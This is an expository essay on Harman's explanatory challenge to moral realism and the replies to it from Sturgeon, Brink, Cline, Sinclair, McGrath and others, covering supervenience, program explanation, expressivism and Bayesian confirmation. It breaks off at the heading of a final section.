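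Harman asks what explains the act of observing, rather than what is observed, because what someone observes, in his sense, may be false. The witch-finder observes that the woman is a witch, and his theory that she made a pact with the devil explains this very well. If he may count "she is a witch" as evidence, his theory will keep passing its tests. But his training and her odd behavior are enough to explain why he *had the thought* that she is a witch, without any mention of a pact. People who disagree about morality can also agree about which thoughts occurred to whom. The man who disapproves of the couple's kiss and the couple themselves can all accept that he thought "That's wrong", even though they disagree about whether it was.

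Harman grants that someone who already accepts the principle about suffering can treat the sight of the burning cat as evidence of wrongdoing, just as someone who already accepts the physics can treat the trail as evidence of a proton. But the physicist's observation also supports the physics itself, because the physics helps explain why the physicist made that observation.

### The argument in steps

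Harman often writes as if the question were only whether moral facts explain moral observations. In his lecture notes *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), Selim Berker follows Sturgeon in arguing that Harman's claim must be broader than this wording suggests. We might also have reason to believe in moral facts if they explain nonmoral observations, or moral beliefs that are not observations, such as a belief about an imagined case.

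Mathematics shows why, since Harman thinks that it gets indirect support from its use in physics. To explain why a proton's trail curves in a magnetic field, for instance, physicists need equations, so the curve is some evidence for the mathematics. If moral facts helped to explain anything non-moral, they could have indirect support too. Harman therefore needs the wider claim that moral facts help to explain no non-moral fact at all. (The fact that the onlooker *thinks* the act is wrong counts as non-moral here, because it is a fact about her psychology.)

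With one addition to Berker's version, the argument runs:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact, or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. No moral fact is part of the best explanation of any non-moral fact.
3. No non-moral fact entails a moral fact.
4. So no non-moral fact is evidence for any moral fact.
5. All our evidence consists, in the end, of non-moral facts, such as facts about what people see and think.
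6. So we have no evidence for any moral fact.

Premise 5 is an addition to Berker's version of the argument. Berker goes straight from the first three premises to the conclusion that we cannot have evidence for moral facts, but that conclusion does not follow if some moral facts are themselves part of our evidence. Schechter makes the premise explicit in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* and regards denying it as a promising reply for a realist.

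The word "best" matters in premise 2. Harman's claim is that explanations of our moral beliefs without moral facts are at least as good as explanations with them. Sturgeon disputes this. According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Harman cannot mean only that moral beliefs can be explained without moral facts, since that would count equally against physical facts. We could explain the physicist's thought without a proton, perhaps by supposing that a colleague had rigged the chamber.

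Harman supports this sweeping claim with only a few cases and the remark that he can see no way for wrongness to affect anyone's senses. Van Fraassen's warning applies here, since there may be a better explanation that includes moral facts and that Harman has not thought of. Harman seems aware of this risk, since he usually writes that moral facts do not *seem* to explain observations.

Premise 3 often goes unstated because it looks obvious. Someone who described the burning of the cat in complete non-moral detail and then denied that it was wrong would be callous, but he would not contradict himself. Hume made a similar point when he complained of writers who pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Without the premise, the argument would fail even if wrongness explained nothing, because we could deduce that an act is wrong from facts about suffering.

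However, supervenience complicates premise 3. If burning the cat is wrong, any act like it in every non-moral respect must be wrong too, so in one sense the non-moral facts do guarantee that the act is wrong. Premise 3 is plausible only if "entails" means that someone could reach the moral conclusion from the non-moral facts using only logic and the meanings of words.

Schechter also thinks that Harman's challenge works best as a principle about when a belief *loses* its justification. The onlooker may start out justified in believing that cruelty is wrong. But she loses that justification if her evidence doesn't entail that anything is wrong and she gets good reason to believe that wrongness plays no part in the best explanation of that evidence. Her position would then be like yours after you learned about Tim and Harry's business.

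### Colors and the average American

Premise 1 mentions entailment as well as explanation because Harman rejects a simpler principle as too strong in the chapter after *Ethics and observation*. That principle, which he considers first, is that we can have evidence for hypotheses of some kind only if such hypotheses sometimes help to explain what we observe. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) attribute a similar principle to him.

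Harman's counterexample is the average American citizen. If the average American has 1.7 children, that fact has never helped to explain why anybody saw a particular American do anything. But we can easily have evidence for it, because we can define it in terms of facts about individual Americans, which do help to explain what people see. Harman concludes that a fact that explains no observations can still be respectable if it reduces to facts that do.

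Color is harder to reduce neatly. A full account of color vision might never mention color. It would describe how a surface reflects light of a certain wavelength, and how the light affects the eye and the brain. Harman thinks this would show only that facts about color are nothing over and above facts about surfaces, light and perceivers, not that nothing has a color. He doubts that anyone could spell out the reduction except vaguely, but our continued use of colors in explanations gives us another reason to believe in them. In his example, we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. We could say the same thing in terms of surfaces and wavelengths, but the explanation would be much more complicated.

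Harman thinks that we have no precise reduction for moral facts, as we do for the average American, and that we don't need them in our everyday explanations of what people observe, the way we need colors. He says it always seems more accurate to explain a moral observation by citing the observer's moral views.

That claim about everyday explanation is doubtful. People often say that a crowd rioted because a verdict was unjust. Harman would say that the crowd rioted because it *thought* the verdict unjust. His explanation is plainly better in some cases, such as when rumor had misreported the verdict, but whether it is always better is less clear. Sturgeon's reply relies on everyday explanations like the first.

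### What a reduction would have to do

Harman finds reduction easy to accept for some evaluative facts that aren't moral. A good watch keeps accurate time. The fact that a watch is good may explain nothing about what its owner observes, but the fact that it keeps accurate time helps to explain why it agrees with the time announced on the radio. Perhaps being a good watch is just a matter of facts like this. Similarly, the judgments that a knife ought to be sharp and that a thief ought to wear gloves are each relative to a function, role or interest, and we can find out by observation whether a thing fulfills its function or serves an interest.

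The example of the thief also shows how much a moral reduction would have to add. A thief ought, as a thief, to wear gloves, but morally he ought not to be stealing. Harman suggests that the moral question is what a person ought to do when we take all interests into account. In Room 306, five patients have an interest in the operation and one man has an interest in preventing it. Most people think his interest should prevail, but it isn't obvious what way of combining interests would give that result.

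Harman replies on the naturalist's behalf that facts can be vague. Doors are sometimes open, even though it may be unclear whether a slightly ajar door is open or shut. Moral facts might likewise depend on interests, roles and functions in a way we can indicate only roughly. A reformer could remove the vagueness by redefining "ought" to mean "would satisfy the most interests", but by that definition the doctor ought to cut up the man in Room 306. Harman thinks the reformer would be giving up morality as we ordinarily understand it, and would be an extreme nihilist.

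Harman also doubts that anyone has shown reduction to be impossible. Ayer's objection to defining "wrong" in terms of pleasure is a version of the open question argument. According to this argument, someone can admit that an act has any given natural features and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong, so wrongness can't consist in having those features. Harman answers that someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is. The argument may refute some claims about what moral words mean, but it doesn't show that wrongness is something other than, say, causing needless suffering.

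Schechter explains that Harman's challenge is harder for some moral realists than for others. Realists who reduce wrongness to something that already explains observations can answer it. Naturalists who think wrongness is irreducible must show that wrongness itself explains something, though they can at least say that it has effects. The challenge is hardest for what the philosopher David Enoch calls robust realism, which holds that moral facts are neither natural nor dependent on us. If only natural things cause natural events, wrongness as robust realists understand it cannot cause anyone's judgment.

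### Harman's conclusion and his relativism

Harman concludes that ethics "remains problematic" and that we must take nihilism seriously, but he does not claim to have shown that nihilism is true. Extreme nihilism implies that slavery was not unjust, which he finds hard to accept, though he adds that people once found it hard to accept that the earth was round. His main reason for not inferring extreme nihilism is that moderate nihilism could also account for the broken explanatory chain between moral principles and observations, and so could a reduction of moral facts to facts that do explain observations.

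Berker's version of the argument goes further than Harman's, ending with a step from our having no evidence for moral facts to there being none. This step is not absurd, since most of us deny that witches exist, rather than merely suspending judgment, once we can explain everything without them. But it requires another principle, that we should disbelieve in whatever we don't need in order to explain things, and the comparison with witches works only if no reduction of moral facts succeeds.

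Even so, readers have often taken Harman for a moral skeptic. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books grouped him with J. L. Mackie, whose book opens by denying that there are objective values, but found Harman less assertive. The MIT slides present his view of evidence as part of an argument for moral skepticism, which concludes that nobody can ever find out that a moral sentence is true.

In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) distinguished relativists, who think that conflicting moral judgments can both be correct, from skeptics, who think that no moral judgment is ever correct. He sided with the relativists and held that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. He was also inclined to think that calling an act wrong makes sense only in relation to some set of demands, just as someone may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player.

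Harman's case for relativism is itself an inference to the best explanation, since he argues that relativism best explains why people's moral views differ so much. In *Harman on Relativism and Moral Diversity*, Drebushenko and Sullivan (1998) object that this inference falls well short of Harman's own standards.

Relativism also seems to give Harman a way to answer his own challenge. If burning a cat is wrong in relation to demands that the onlooker accepts, her acceptance of them is a psychological fact that helps to explain why she condemns the youths. But if, as moral realists believe, the act would be wrong even if nobody accepted any demand against it, her acceptance would not explain why it was wrong.

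## Do moral facts help explain what people judge and do?

Sturgeon answered Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985). He argued that people often explain events by citing moral facts, that many of these explanations are reasonable, and that even Harman's example of the burning cat does not support Harman's view.

### Three explanations from history

Sturgeon's best-known example is that Hitler started a world war and ordered the murder of millions because he was morally depraved. His depravity also helps explain why we believe he was depraved.

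Another example concerns the Donner Party, a group of emigrants trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Midshipman Woodworth was in charge of a rescue, but he saw to his own comfort instead of organizing an effective search. Sturgeon accepts a historian's explanation that Woodworth acted this way because he was "no damned good".

Sturgeon's third example explains the opinions of many people. Slavery was an ancient institution and existed throughout the New World, but widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. Historians could dispute this, but it is an ordinary kind of historical claim.

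Harman could say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, and that whether they were depraved makes no difference. Sturgeon answers that Hitler was depraved because he had those beliefs and desires, so the moral and psychological explanations don't compete. This seems right, but it does not show that calling him depraved adds anything to the psychological explanation.

### Sturgeon's test

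Sturgeon proposes a test for whether a moral fact is relevant to an explanation. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact, that fact would still have obtained if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. So we should ask whether the onlooker would still have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong.

Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and that our ordinary moral views are roughly correct. This is fair, because Harman's claim is that moral facts would be irrelevant to the onlooker's judgment even if they existed. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, sets out Sturgeon's reasoning about the cat, which we can divide into five steps:

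1. Burning the cat is wrong, and its pointless cruelty makes it wrong.
2. By supervenience, any act exactly like it in every non-moral respect would be wrong too.
3. So if the youths had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur.
4. If the onlooker had seen them doing that, she would not have thought "That's wrong."
5. So if the act had not been wrong, she would not have judged it wrong.

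The fourth step is a factual claim about the onlooker, and it would be false of some people. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who hates children and thinks any who are having fun must be up to no good. He would condemn the youths whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act would not help to explain his judgment.

The results of the test depend on the moral views of whoever applies it, although it seems to separate people who respond to wrongness from people who respond only to their own prejudices. The man raised to despise marriage between people of different races thinks the couple's kiss is wrong because of their races. On his view, if the kiss had not been wrong, the couple would have been of the same race and he would not have objected, so he passes the test. Sturgeon can therefore use the test to show that moral facts would be relevant if our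 moral views were roughly true, but not to show that those views are true.

### Changing the morality and nothing else

Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still judge the act wrong if its wrongness were the only thing that changed. Suppose the youths burn the cat exactly as before, for the same reasons and causing it the same agony, but this is not wrong. The onlooker would still judge it wrong, since she would see and hear the same things and would have had the same upbringing.

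Sturgeon accepts this but thinks it begs the question against the realist. To imagine that burning a cat for fun is fine, we have to imagine that our basic moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. Our judgments would then of course be unreliable, but only someone who already doubts those beliefs will think this tells us anything about our actual judgments.

He adds that the same procedure would discredit protons. Suppose that the vapor trail and the physicist's training are the same, but that the physicist's theory is badly wrong and such trails have nothing to do with protons. The physicist would still think, "There goes a proton." Field, in an MPhil thesis on the dispute, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was involved in burning. They continued to see signs of it although it did not exist. Harman wanted an argument that threatens ethics but not physics,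 so he cannot rely on a supposition that would damage both.

The parallel between the proton and the wrongness of burning the cat is close but imperfect. If no proton caused the trail, something else must have, and physicists can look for it, for instance by seeing how the trail bends in a magnetic field. But if burning the cat were not wrong, nothing else would be different, so there would be nothing to look for.

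A realist can reply that if the cat's suffering makes the act wrong, an identical act that is not wrong may be as impossible as a world in which seven is not prime, so we can't learn much by asking what would happen if the act were not wrong. But if we can't vary the wrongness separately from the suffering, we can't use the test to find out whether the onlooker responds to both or only to the suffering.

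### A gunshot and a rude noise

This is the weakness that Harman exploited in his answer of 1986. He said that the truth of Sturgeon's conditional, that she would not have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong, is not enough. In a passage that Field quotes, Harman asks for an account of how the actual wrongness of the act could help to explain the disapproval, and adds that "we have to be able to believe in this account." It would be no use to make something up, for example that wrongness changes the light that reaches the onlooker's eyes. (Ronald Dworkin later gave the name "morons" to the moral particles that wrong acts would have to give off.)

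Harman also pointed out that Sturgeon's conditional is compatible with moral epiphenomenalism, the view that wrongness depends on the non-moral facts but has no effects. An epiphenomenalist agrees that the onlooker would not have objected if the act had not been wrong, because the cat would not have been suffering. But on this view, the suffering explains her judgment, and the wrongness only accompanies the suffering.

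*Moral explanation* (Majors 2007) surveys the limitations of Sturgeon's test. The main one is that something can pass the test without causing the outcome. When someone fires a gun, for example, there is a flash at the muzzle, and a bullet kills the victim. Without the flash, the gun would presumably not have gone off, and the victim would have lived. The flash therefore passes the test, although it did not cause the death, because the firing caused both.

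We could repair the test by supposing that the gun fires as before but a device hides the flash. The victim still dies, so the flash is irrelevant. But the same repair in the cat case would keep the fire and the suffering and remove only the wrongness, and Sturgeon rejects that supposition. He could say that no device removes an act's wrongness and leaves the rest alone. That is true, but it shows only that we cannot run the repaired test on wrongness. It does not show that wrongness passes the test.

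In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare slides, Donald rudely shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room while a tape recorder is running. If he had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. His rudeness passes Sturgeon's test, but the recorder was responding to the sound. This example is closer to the cat case than the gunshot is, because the rudeness depends on the shout and its circumstances much as wrongness depends on cruelty.

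However, if Donald had shouted "Boo!" at a Halloween party, where it isn't rude, the tape would have sounded the same, but the other guests would have laughed. Their annoyance varies with the circumstances that make a shout rude, which is some reason to say that they respond to its rudeness. The onlooker is more like the guests than the recorder if she would also react differently to a vet who had to hurt a cat to save it.

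Sturgeon replied to Harman in *Harman on moral explanations of natural facts* (1986). Field reports that Sturgeon accepted that moral epiphenomenalism is logically possible but asked for an independent reason to believe it. We could similarly say that pain causes nothing and that the brain states it depends on do all the causing, but hardly anybody concludes that patients never groan because they are in pain.

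The philosopher Alexander Miller objected that Sturgeon offered his test as sufficient to show that a fact is relevant, but that it is not sufficient if wrongness could pass it and still have no influence on anything. Miller seems right, and the muzzle flash example supports the same conclusion without any moral assumptions. The test's failure does not show that Sturgeon's explanations are bad, but to defend them, a realist needs cases in which we would lose something by leaving out the moral fact.

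### Apartheid and the cracked glass

David Brink, the realist who devised the test about Zenobia's promise, offered such a case in 1989. Racial oppression in apartheid South Africa consisted of particular social, economic and legal restrictions, such as laws about where black people could live. A historian could explain the protests against the regime by listing these restrictions. Brink thinks it is better to cite the oppression, because slightly different restrictions would also have been oppressive and led to protest. The possible sets of restrictions have only their oppressiveness in common.

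Philosophers call a property *multiply realizable* when it can consist in different things on different occasions. Pain is the usual example, since an octopus and a human might both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different. Many philosophers infer that we should not identify pain with any one kind of brain state, and Brink and Sturgeon take a similar view of moral properties.

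Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a general account of such cases in *Program explanation* (1990). They imagine water boiling in a closed glass container until the glass cracks. We could explain the crack by describing the molecules that struck a particular bond in the glass hard enough to break it. This is a process explanation, which cites the properties that directly produced the effect. We could also say that the glass cracked because the water was boiling.

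When boiling water cracks a glass, particular molecules crack it by striking it, but the boiling ensures that some molecules or other will strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures a result that events in the machinery produce. We learn from it that if those particular molecules had missed, others would have cracked the glass. We don't learn this from the process explanation, which cites only the molecules that struck. If only process explanations counted, chemistry, biology and psychology might have no causal explanations to offer.

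Miller considered whether wrongness could work the same way. The wrongness of burning the cat would not affect the onlooker directly, but it would ensure that the act had some non-moral feature that did. If the youths had thrown stones at the cat instead, she would still have thought "That's wrong," and we would miss this if we explained her judgment only by the gasoline and the flames.

This seems less convincing for wrongness than for temperature. Boiling ensures that something will strike the glass, but the wrongness of what the youths are doing does not ensure that their act has any feature the onlooker would notice. If they were selling a stolen cat, she would walk past without a thought. Cruelty is a better candidate, because a cruel act usually involves visible suffering. Oppression is too, since the people who suffer it can hardly fail to notice.

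Miller rejected the idea for another reason. He argued that a being who knew what every molecule does, and what it would have done in every relevantly similar situation, would lose nothing by never mentioning temperature. He concluded that program explanations are indispensable only to creatures with limited knowledge, and that such explanations can't establish what exists. Mark Nelson replied that the being would know *that* the glass would have cracked anyway but not *why*, since a list of outcomes does not explain the pattern in them.

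Nelson's reply is persuasive, and Miller's argument would apply to temperature as much as to wrongness. We might still justify belief in temperature by identifying it with the average kinetic energy of molecules, but then a naturalist could try to justify belief in wrongness by a similar reduction. Neil Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, concludes more modestly that a good explanation gives people with our limitations a reason to believe in what it mentions, though that reason need not guarantee that the thing exists.

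### Do beliefs about injustice do the explaining?

Brian Leiter thinks that an explanation that mentions only beliefs is usually better than one that cites moral facts. As Cline reports, Leiter says that people's perception of honesty, rather than honesty itself, produces trust. A successful swindler wins trust without being honest, and people may distrust an honest man with a shifty manner. Similarly, South Africans may have protested because they *believed* that the regime was unjust, as Harman would say of a crowd that riots over a verdict.

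The usual reply is to ask why they believed it. Cline, citing Brink, finds it plausible that people thought there was racial oppression in South Africa because there was. On this view the oppression explains the belief, which explains the protest, just as the proton explains the vapor trail, which explains the physicist's thought. Sinclair adds that injustice may provoke violence among people who have no concept of justice, and so no belief about injustice that could explain what they do.

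Leiter also says that explaining Hitler's crimes by his depravity only restates what needs explaining. He would be right if the crimes were our only evidence of the depravity. The explanation would then be as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. But a biographer might find cruelty and contempt for others in Hitler's earlier life, and could then explain the crimes by a character for which she had independent evidence. Likewise, Woodworth's character could explain what he did in the mountains if he had behaved selfishly before anyone sent him there.

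Judith Jarvis Thomson accepts that people respond to real conditions and not only to their own beliefs, but she denies that the moral character of those conditions helps explain the response. She argues that a remark's rudeness explains nothing, because the non-moral features that make it rude are the full explanation. On this view, the evictions and police raids in South Africa would explain the protests, and the fact that the evictions and raids were oppressive would add nothing.

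Sturgeon answers that Thomson's principle would also rule out psychological and biological explanations, since every thought and every strand of DNA depends on facts about particles. If the facts something depends on always replace it in explanations, then nobody ever raised an umbrella because she believed it was raining. The MIT slides make a similar point with a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. If the pigeon will peck at anything red, the dot's being crimson is enough to make it peck, but its being red is still relevant. Red is arguably the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet dot too.

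Sturgeon's answer defeats the general principle, but it does not show that wrongness resembles redness. We can find out what the pigeon responds to by showing it dots of many colors, and we could likewise show the onlooker many kinds of act. If she condemned theft, betrayal and torture, and the only thing these had in common was their wrongness, wrongness would explain her judgments better than any single base property. But if she condemned exactly what her parents had condemned, including some harmless things, her upbringing would explain her judgments better. We can identify red dots without relying on the pigeon's responses, but we can tell these two cases apart only if we can also identify wrong acts without relying on the onlooker's judgment.

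### Are the best examples moral at all?

Cline grants that honesty produces trust and that oppression causes protest. His objection is that these may not be *moral* explanations. His target is Cornell realism, the view of Sturgeon and Brink that moral properties are natural but irreducible. (The name comes from the university where Sturgeon taught.)

"Honesty", "selfishness" and "oppression" express thick concepts, as "cruel" does. Some philosophers think we could in principle separate what such a word describes from the evaluation it conveys, and others think the description makes no sense apart from the evaluation. Both sides usually agree that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen denies this, and Cline relies on his account.

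Väyrynen's evidence comes from what happens when people deny such claims. Suppose two people who both disapprove of lewdness are discussing one of Madonna's stage shows. One says it is lewd, and the other says it isn't. The second speaker is denying that the show is sexually explicit enough to count as lewd, not that lewd shows are bad. Her denial leaves their disapproval of lewdness in place, which suggests that the disapproval was not part of what the first speaker asserted.

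Some implications that survive denial do belong to the meaning of a sentence. "Anna doesn't regret drinking instant coffee this morning" still implies that she drank it. It makes no sense to say, "Whether or not Anna drank it, she regrets drinking it," but it does make sense to say, "Whether or not the show is lewd, there is nothing bad about it." Väyrynen concludes that the disapproval conveyed by "lewd" comes from attitudes that speakers know they share. Similarly, a person who distrusts genetically modified food can convey disapproval to a like-minded friend just by mentioning that Jim feeds it to his children.

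Cline applies this to an explanation of why police arrested the singer Jim Morrison, whom they accused of exposing himself at a concert in Miami in 1969. Assuming that Morrison did it, his lewd behavior led to his arrest. That explanation is just as good whether lewdness is bad or harmless, so accepting it doesn't require believing that anything is bad. If honesty and oppression are like lewdness, then Brink's explanation of the protests doesn't commit anyone to moral facts either. A naturalist who *identifies* badness with some descriptive property can still count such an explanation as moral, but the Cornell realists reject such identities.

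They could fall back on explanations that use thin concepts such as "good" and "bad", but Cline thinks these explain very little. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" is a worse explanation than "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize," because many good people have no chance of winning one. Someone who knew only that Woodworth was no damned good could not tell whether he was a bank robber, a bully or a man who was rude in public. We understand the failed rescue much better if we know that he was cowardly and selfish. Likewise, knowing that Zenobia is trustworthy helps us predict that she will keep her promise better than knowing that she is good.

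Cline assumes that Väyrynen's account is roughly true and admits that it is controversial. "Lewd" is also a convenient example, since many people see nothing wrong with lewdness. It is much harder to make sense of saying that burning the cat was cruel but not bad in any way. When Sinclair quotes Brink's passage about South Africa, he replaces "racial oppression" with "injustice". Calling a law unjust but in no way bad sounds close to a contradiction, so the explanation in terms of injustice seems to be a moral one. But it is less informative, because a rigged scholarship exam is unjust too and does not lead to mass protests.

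Some general moral explanations may avoid this problem. For example, perhaps good people tend to lead flourishing lives, whatever form their goodness takes. Cline replies that a reductive naturalist could give the same explanation, for instance by identifying goodness with what an ideally rational version of oneself would recommend. So even if Cline is right, his objection applies to irreducible moral properties, not to every form of moral realism.

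### Could an expressivist say the same things?

Sinclair accepts that some moral explanations are good and that we would lose information without them, but he denies that this gives us a reason to be realists. Leiter had objected that any argument from good explanations to realism begs the question, because some philosophers of science reject inference to the best explanation. Sinclair replies that someone can reject moral realism without rejecting that inference. His own objection is that Brink's example shows only that the word "injustice" is useful in explaining the protests. We have reason to believe in a property if a word in a good explanation *refers* to it, but expressivists deny that words like "injustice" refer to moral properties.

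Sinclair shows how an expressivist could account for the usefulness of moral explanations. Suppose that David says the protest movement in South Africa resulted from the injustices of the regime. According to the expressivist, he uses "injustice" to express disapproval. Suppose also that his moral standard leads him to disapprove of any regime with at least one of three non-moral features. If we know his standard, we can learn from his remark that the regime had one of these features and that this feature caused the protests. We can also learn that the protests would have occurred if the regime had had either of the others. This is the same extra information that made program explanations attractive.

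Sinclair concedes that someone who does not know David's standard will learn much less. This looks like a disadvantage, because we seem to understand a stranger who tells us that injustice caused a rebellion. An expressivist can answer that most people's standards for injustice overlap a good deal, and that when a stranger's standard turns out to be very different from ours, we find we did not know what he was telling us about the regime.

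A realist might insist that we should assume words in explanations refer to properties, as we do with "round" and "six feet tall", unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Sinclair replies that expressivism is a plausible alternative account of moral words, whereas nobody has a plausible alternative for words like "round". He suggests that a realist could look for people who offer moral explanations but are indifferent to morality. For example, a mine owner who cares nothing for justice might predict that the injustice of the apartheid laws will lead to strikes, and he does not seem to be expressing disapproval.

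Even this is not decisive, because he may only mean that the laws are what other people call unjust. The realist could also argue independently that moral words refer to real properties. But Sinclair points out that this argument would then count against expressivism by itself, and the explanations would not add to it.

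## Must a moral fact explain something before we may believe in it?

Even if Harman is right that wrongness never helps explain anything people think or do, the onlooker might still have good reason to believe that burning the cat was wrong. To rule this out, Harman needs the explanatory requirement, the principle that we may believe in a kind of fact only if such facts help explain our observations. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, names Judith Jarvis Thomson, Russ Shafer-Landau and David Enoch among the philosophers who reject it. They think we can know some moral facts even if those facts explain nothing in the natural world.

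### What Harman requires

Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, states a strict form of the requirement, on which a person is justified in believing only claims about which judgments she makes and claims that are part of the best explanation of why she makes them. Pust includes the first kind because there must be something to explain.

On this strict version, the onlooker has no right to her belief unless wrongness helps to explain one of her judgments. On Schechter's looser version, she may keep it until someone gives her good reason to think that wrongness explains nothing. The looser version fits better with Harman's view that the beliefs a person starts from have a privileged status.

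Elizabeth Tropman argued that realists can dismiss the requirement without meeting it. In her example, borrowed from Thomson, Alice keeps her word at great sacrifice, and Charles believes that she acted justly. Harman would ask whether the justice of Alice's act explains Charles's belief. Tropman replied that such an explanation could make *our* belief about Alice credible only if Charles's belief were already credible, and that the credibility of beliefs like his is the point in dispute.

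Tilley answers that we only need to be confident that Charles *has* the belief. This is an ordinary psychological fact, and a claim gains at least a little credibility if it belongs to a very good explanation of such a fact, however foolish the belief. We can ask whether galaxies help explain an astronomer's belief in galaxies without first assuming that she is right. Tilley adds that even if Tropman's argument worked, it would not count against the usual version of the requirement. Her argument depends on Harman holding that explaining moral beliefs is *enough* to make a moral claim credible, but he holds only that it is necessary.

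### Barometers and sunburn

A fact need not explain the evidence for it. A falling barometer is good evidence that there will be a storm tomorrow, but tomorrow's storm does not explain why the barometer fell today. Schechter's example is a pot of water on the stove. You can know that it will boil, although its boiling plays no part in explaining your belief. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Thomson, Smith's staying out in the sun all day is evidence that he will be sunburned tomorrow, but the sunburn does not explain why he stayed out.

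A defender of the requirement can point out that low air pressure explains both the needle's position and the storm. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, consider a repair like this. On this version, you should give up a belief if you think that neither the belief nor the fact explains the other, and that nothing explains both. If you see a fire in the fireplace and infer that smoke is leaving the chimney, you may keep your belief, because the fire explains both the belief and the smoke.

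But then the onlooker may keep her belief too, since Harman accepts that the cat's suffering could explain both her belief and the wrongness of the act. Her belief would be related to the wrongness much as the barometer is related to the storm.

A skeptic can reply that we know low pressure brings storms because people have watched storms follow it, whereas nobody has watched wrongness follow suffering. Korman and Locke favor a requirement that captures this difference. They think you should give up a belief about some subject if you think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts about that subject. Past storms help explain why we expect one tomorrow, so we may go on expecting it. If no wrong act's wrongness ever explained anyone's moral belief, the onlooker must give up the moral belief. They admit this version has problems. If the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow counts as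 a belief about the future, we would have to give it up, because no future fact has ever explained a belief.

### A witness with a good record

McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, distinguishes whether observation can confirm moral claims from whether moral facts explain observations. She thinks these seem to be the same question only if we assume, with Harman, that confirmation is the converse of explanation. Without this assumption, even a realist who thinks that moral facts cause nothing and that we can know them without experience can agree that experience also confirms moral claims. McGrath still thinks moral explanations differ from some non-moral ones in an important metaphysical way.

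Confirmation can be defined in terms of probability, without mentioning explanation. Ballivian (2020), in *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*, approaches McGrath's work using such a definition: evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence than without it. This is a weak notion of support, because even a tiny increase in probability counts.

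Suppose, purely for illustration, that a neighbor did something yesterday and you think it is 50 percent likely that the act was wrong. Then you learn that a witness saw it and thought, "That's wrong." She makes this judgment in 95 percent of the cases in which someone acts wrongly and in 10 percent of the others. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the act was wrong is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90.

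If she thinks "That's wrong" 60 percent of the time whether or not the act is wrong, the probability stays where it was:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.5.

The calculation doesn't depend on why her judgments match the wrongness of the acts. Even if only the suffering affects her and the wrongness merely accompanies it, her judgment is still good evidence.

However, to estimate the 95 percent and the 10 percent, we would have to collect acts that the witness has judged, sort them into wrong and not wrong, and count how often she agreed. We cannot do the sorting without moral views. If the man raised to despise marriage between people of different races did the sorting, he would give a high score to anyone who shared his prejudice. By contrast, we can score a barometer by waiting to see whether a storm comes, and even people with different moral views will give it the same score.

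The calculation also treats two kinds of ignorance alike. If you don't know what the neighbor did, the witness's judgment makes it more likely that he cheated or hurt someone than that he mowed his lawn, and you can judge from your own moral views whether such acts are wrong. But you might know exactly what he did and be unsure whether it was wrong, for example if he had a vet painlessly kill a healthy dog he no longer wanted. Her judgment then helps only if she would have been less likely to make it if such acts were not wrong. Harman would say that she would have made it anyway because of her upbringing, in which case the two rates are equal and the probability stays at 0.5. So it is much easier to get evidence in this way that a particular act was wrong than to get evidence for a moral principle, and Harman's main doubt is whether we can test principles against the world.

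McGrath has an example in which evidence does seem to count against a moral principle, and Phillips (2020) describes its general form in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of McGrath's book of the same name. Suppose you believe that eating meat is seriously wrong, and that your grandmother is a good person who would never regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you learn that she eats meat every Sunday. Depending on the details, you may reasonably become less sure that eating meat is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive but notes that the discovery bears on the principle only because of what you assume about your grandmother. Astronomers also need extra assumptions to test their theories, as Duhem saw, but the assumption here is partly moral.

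Ballivian describes another of McGrath's characters, Ted, who thinks that marriages between people of different races are morally problematic and therefore expects them to harm the couples and society. If he found that the couples and their towns were doing as well as others, he would have some evidence against his moral belief, and people who disagree with him morally could check that evidence. But he could keep the belief by deciding that some wrongs do no visible harm.

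Korman and Locke don't object in general to using moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs. We can't check that our senses are reliable without relying on them, and if we needed an independent check on every source of belief before using it, we could never begin. They think we are entitled to trust our moral beliefs by default, as we trust perception and memory, until we get a reason not to. So someone who uses her own moral views to estimate the witness's 95 percent isn't cheating. But she may lose the entitlement. Suppose you have been using a toy fortune-telling ball to find out who has a crush on you. Once you realize that people's crushes have no influence on the ball's answers, you can't defend your beliefs by consulting it again. Korman and Locke think realists are in this position if they admit that moral facts have no explanatory connection with moral beliefs.

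### Does the requirement undermine itself?

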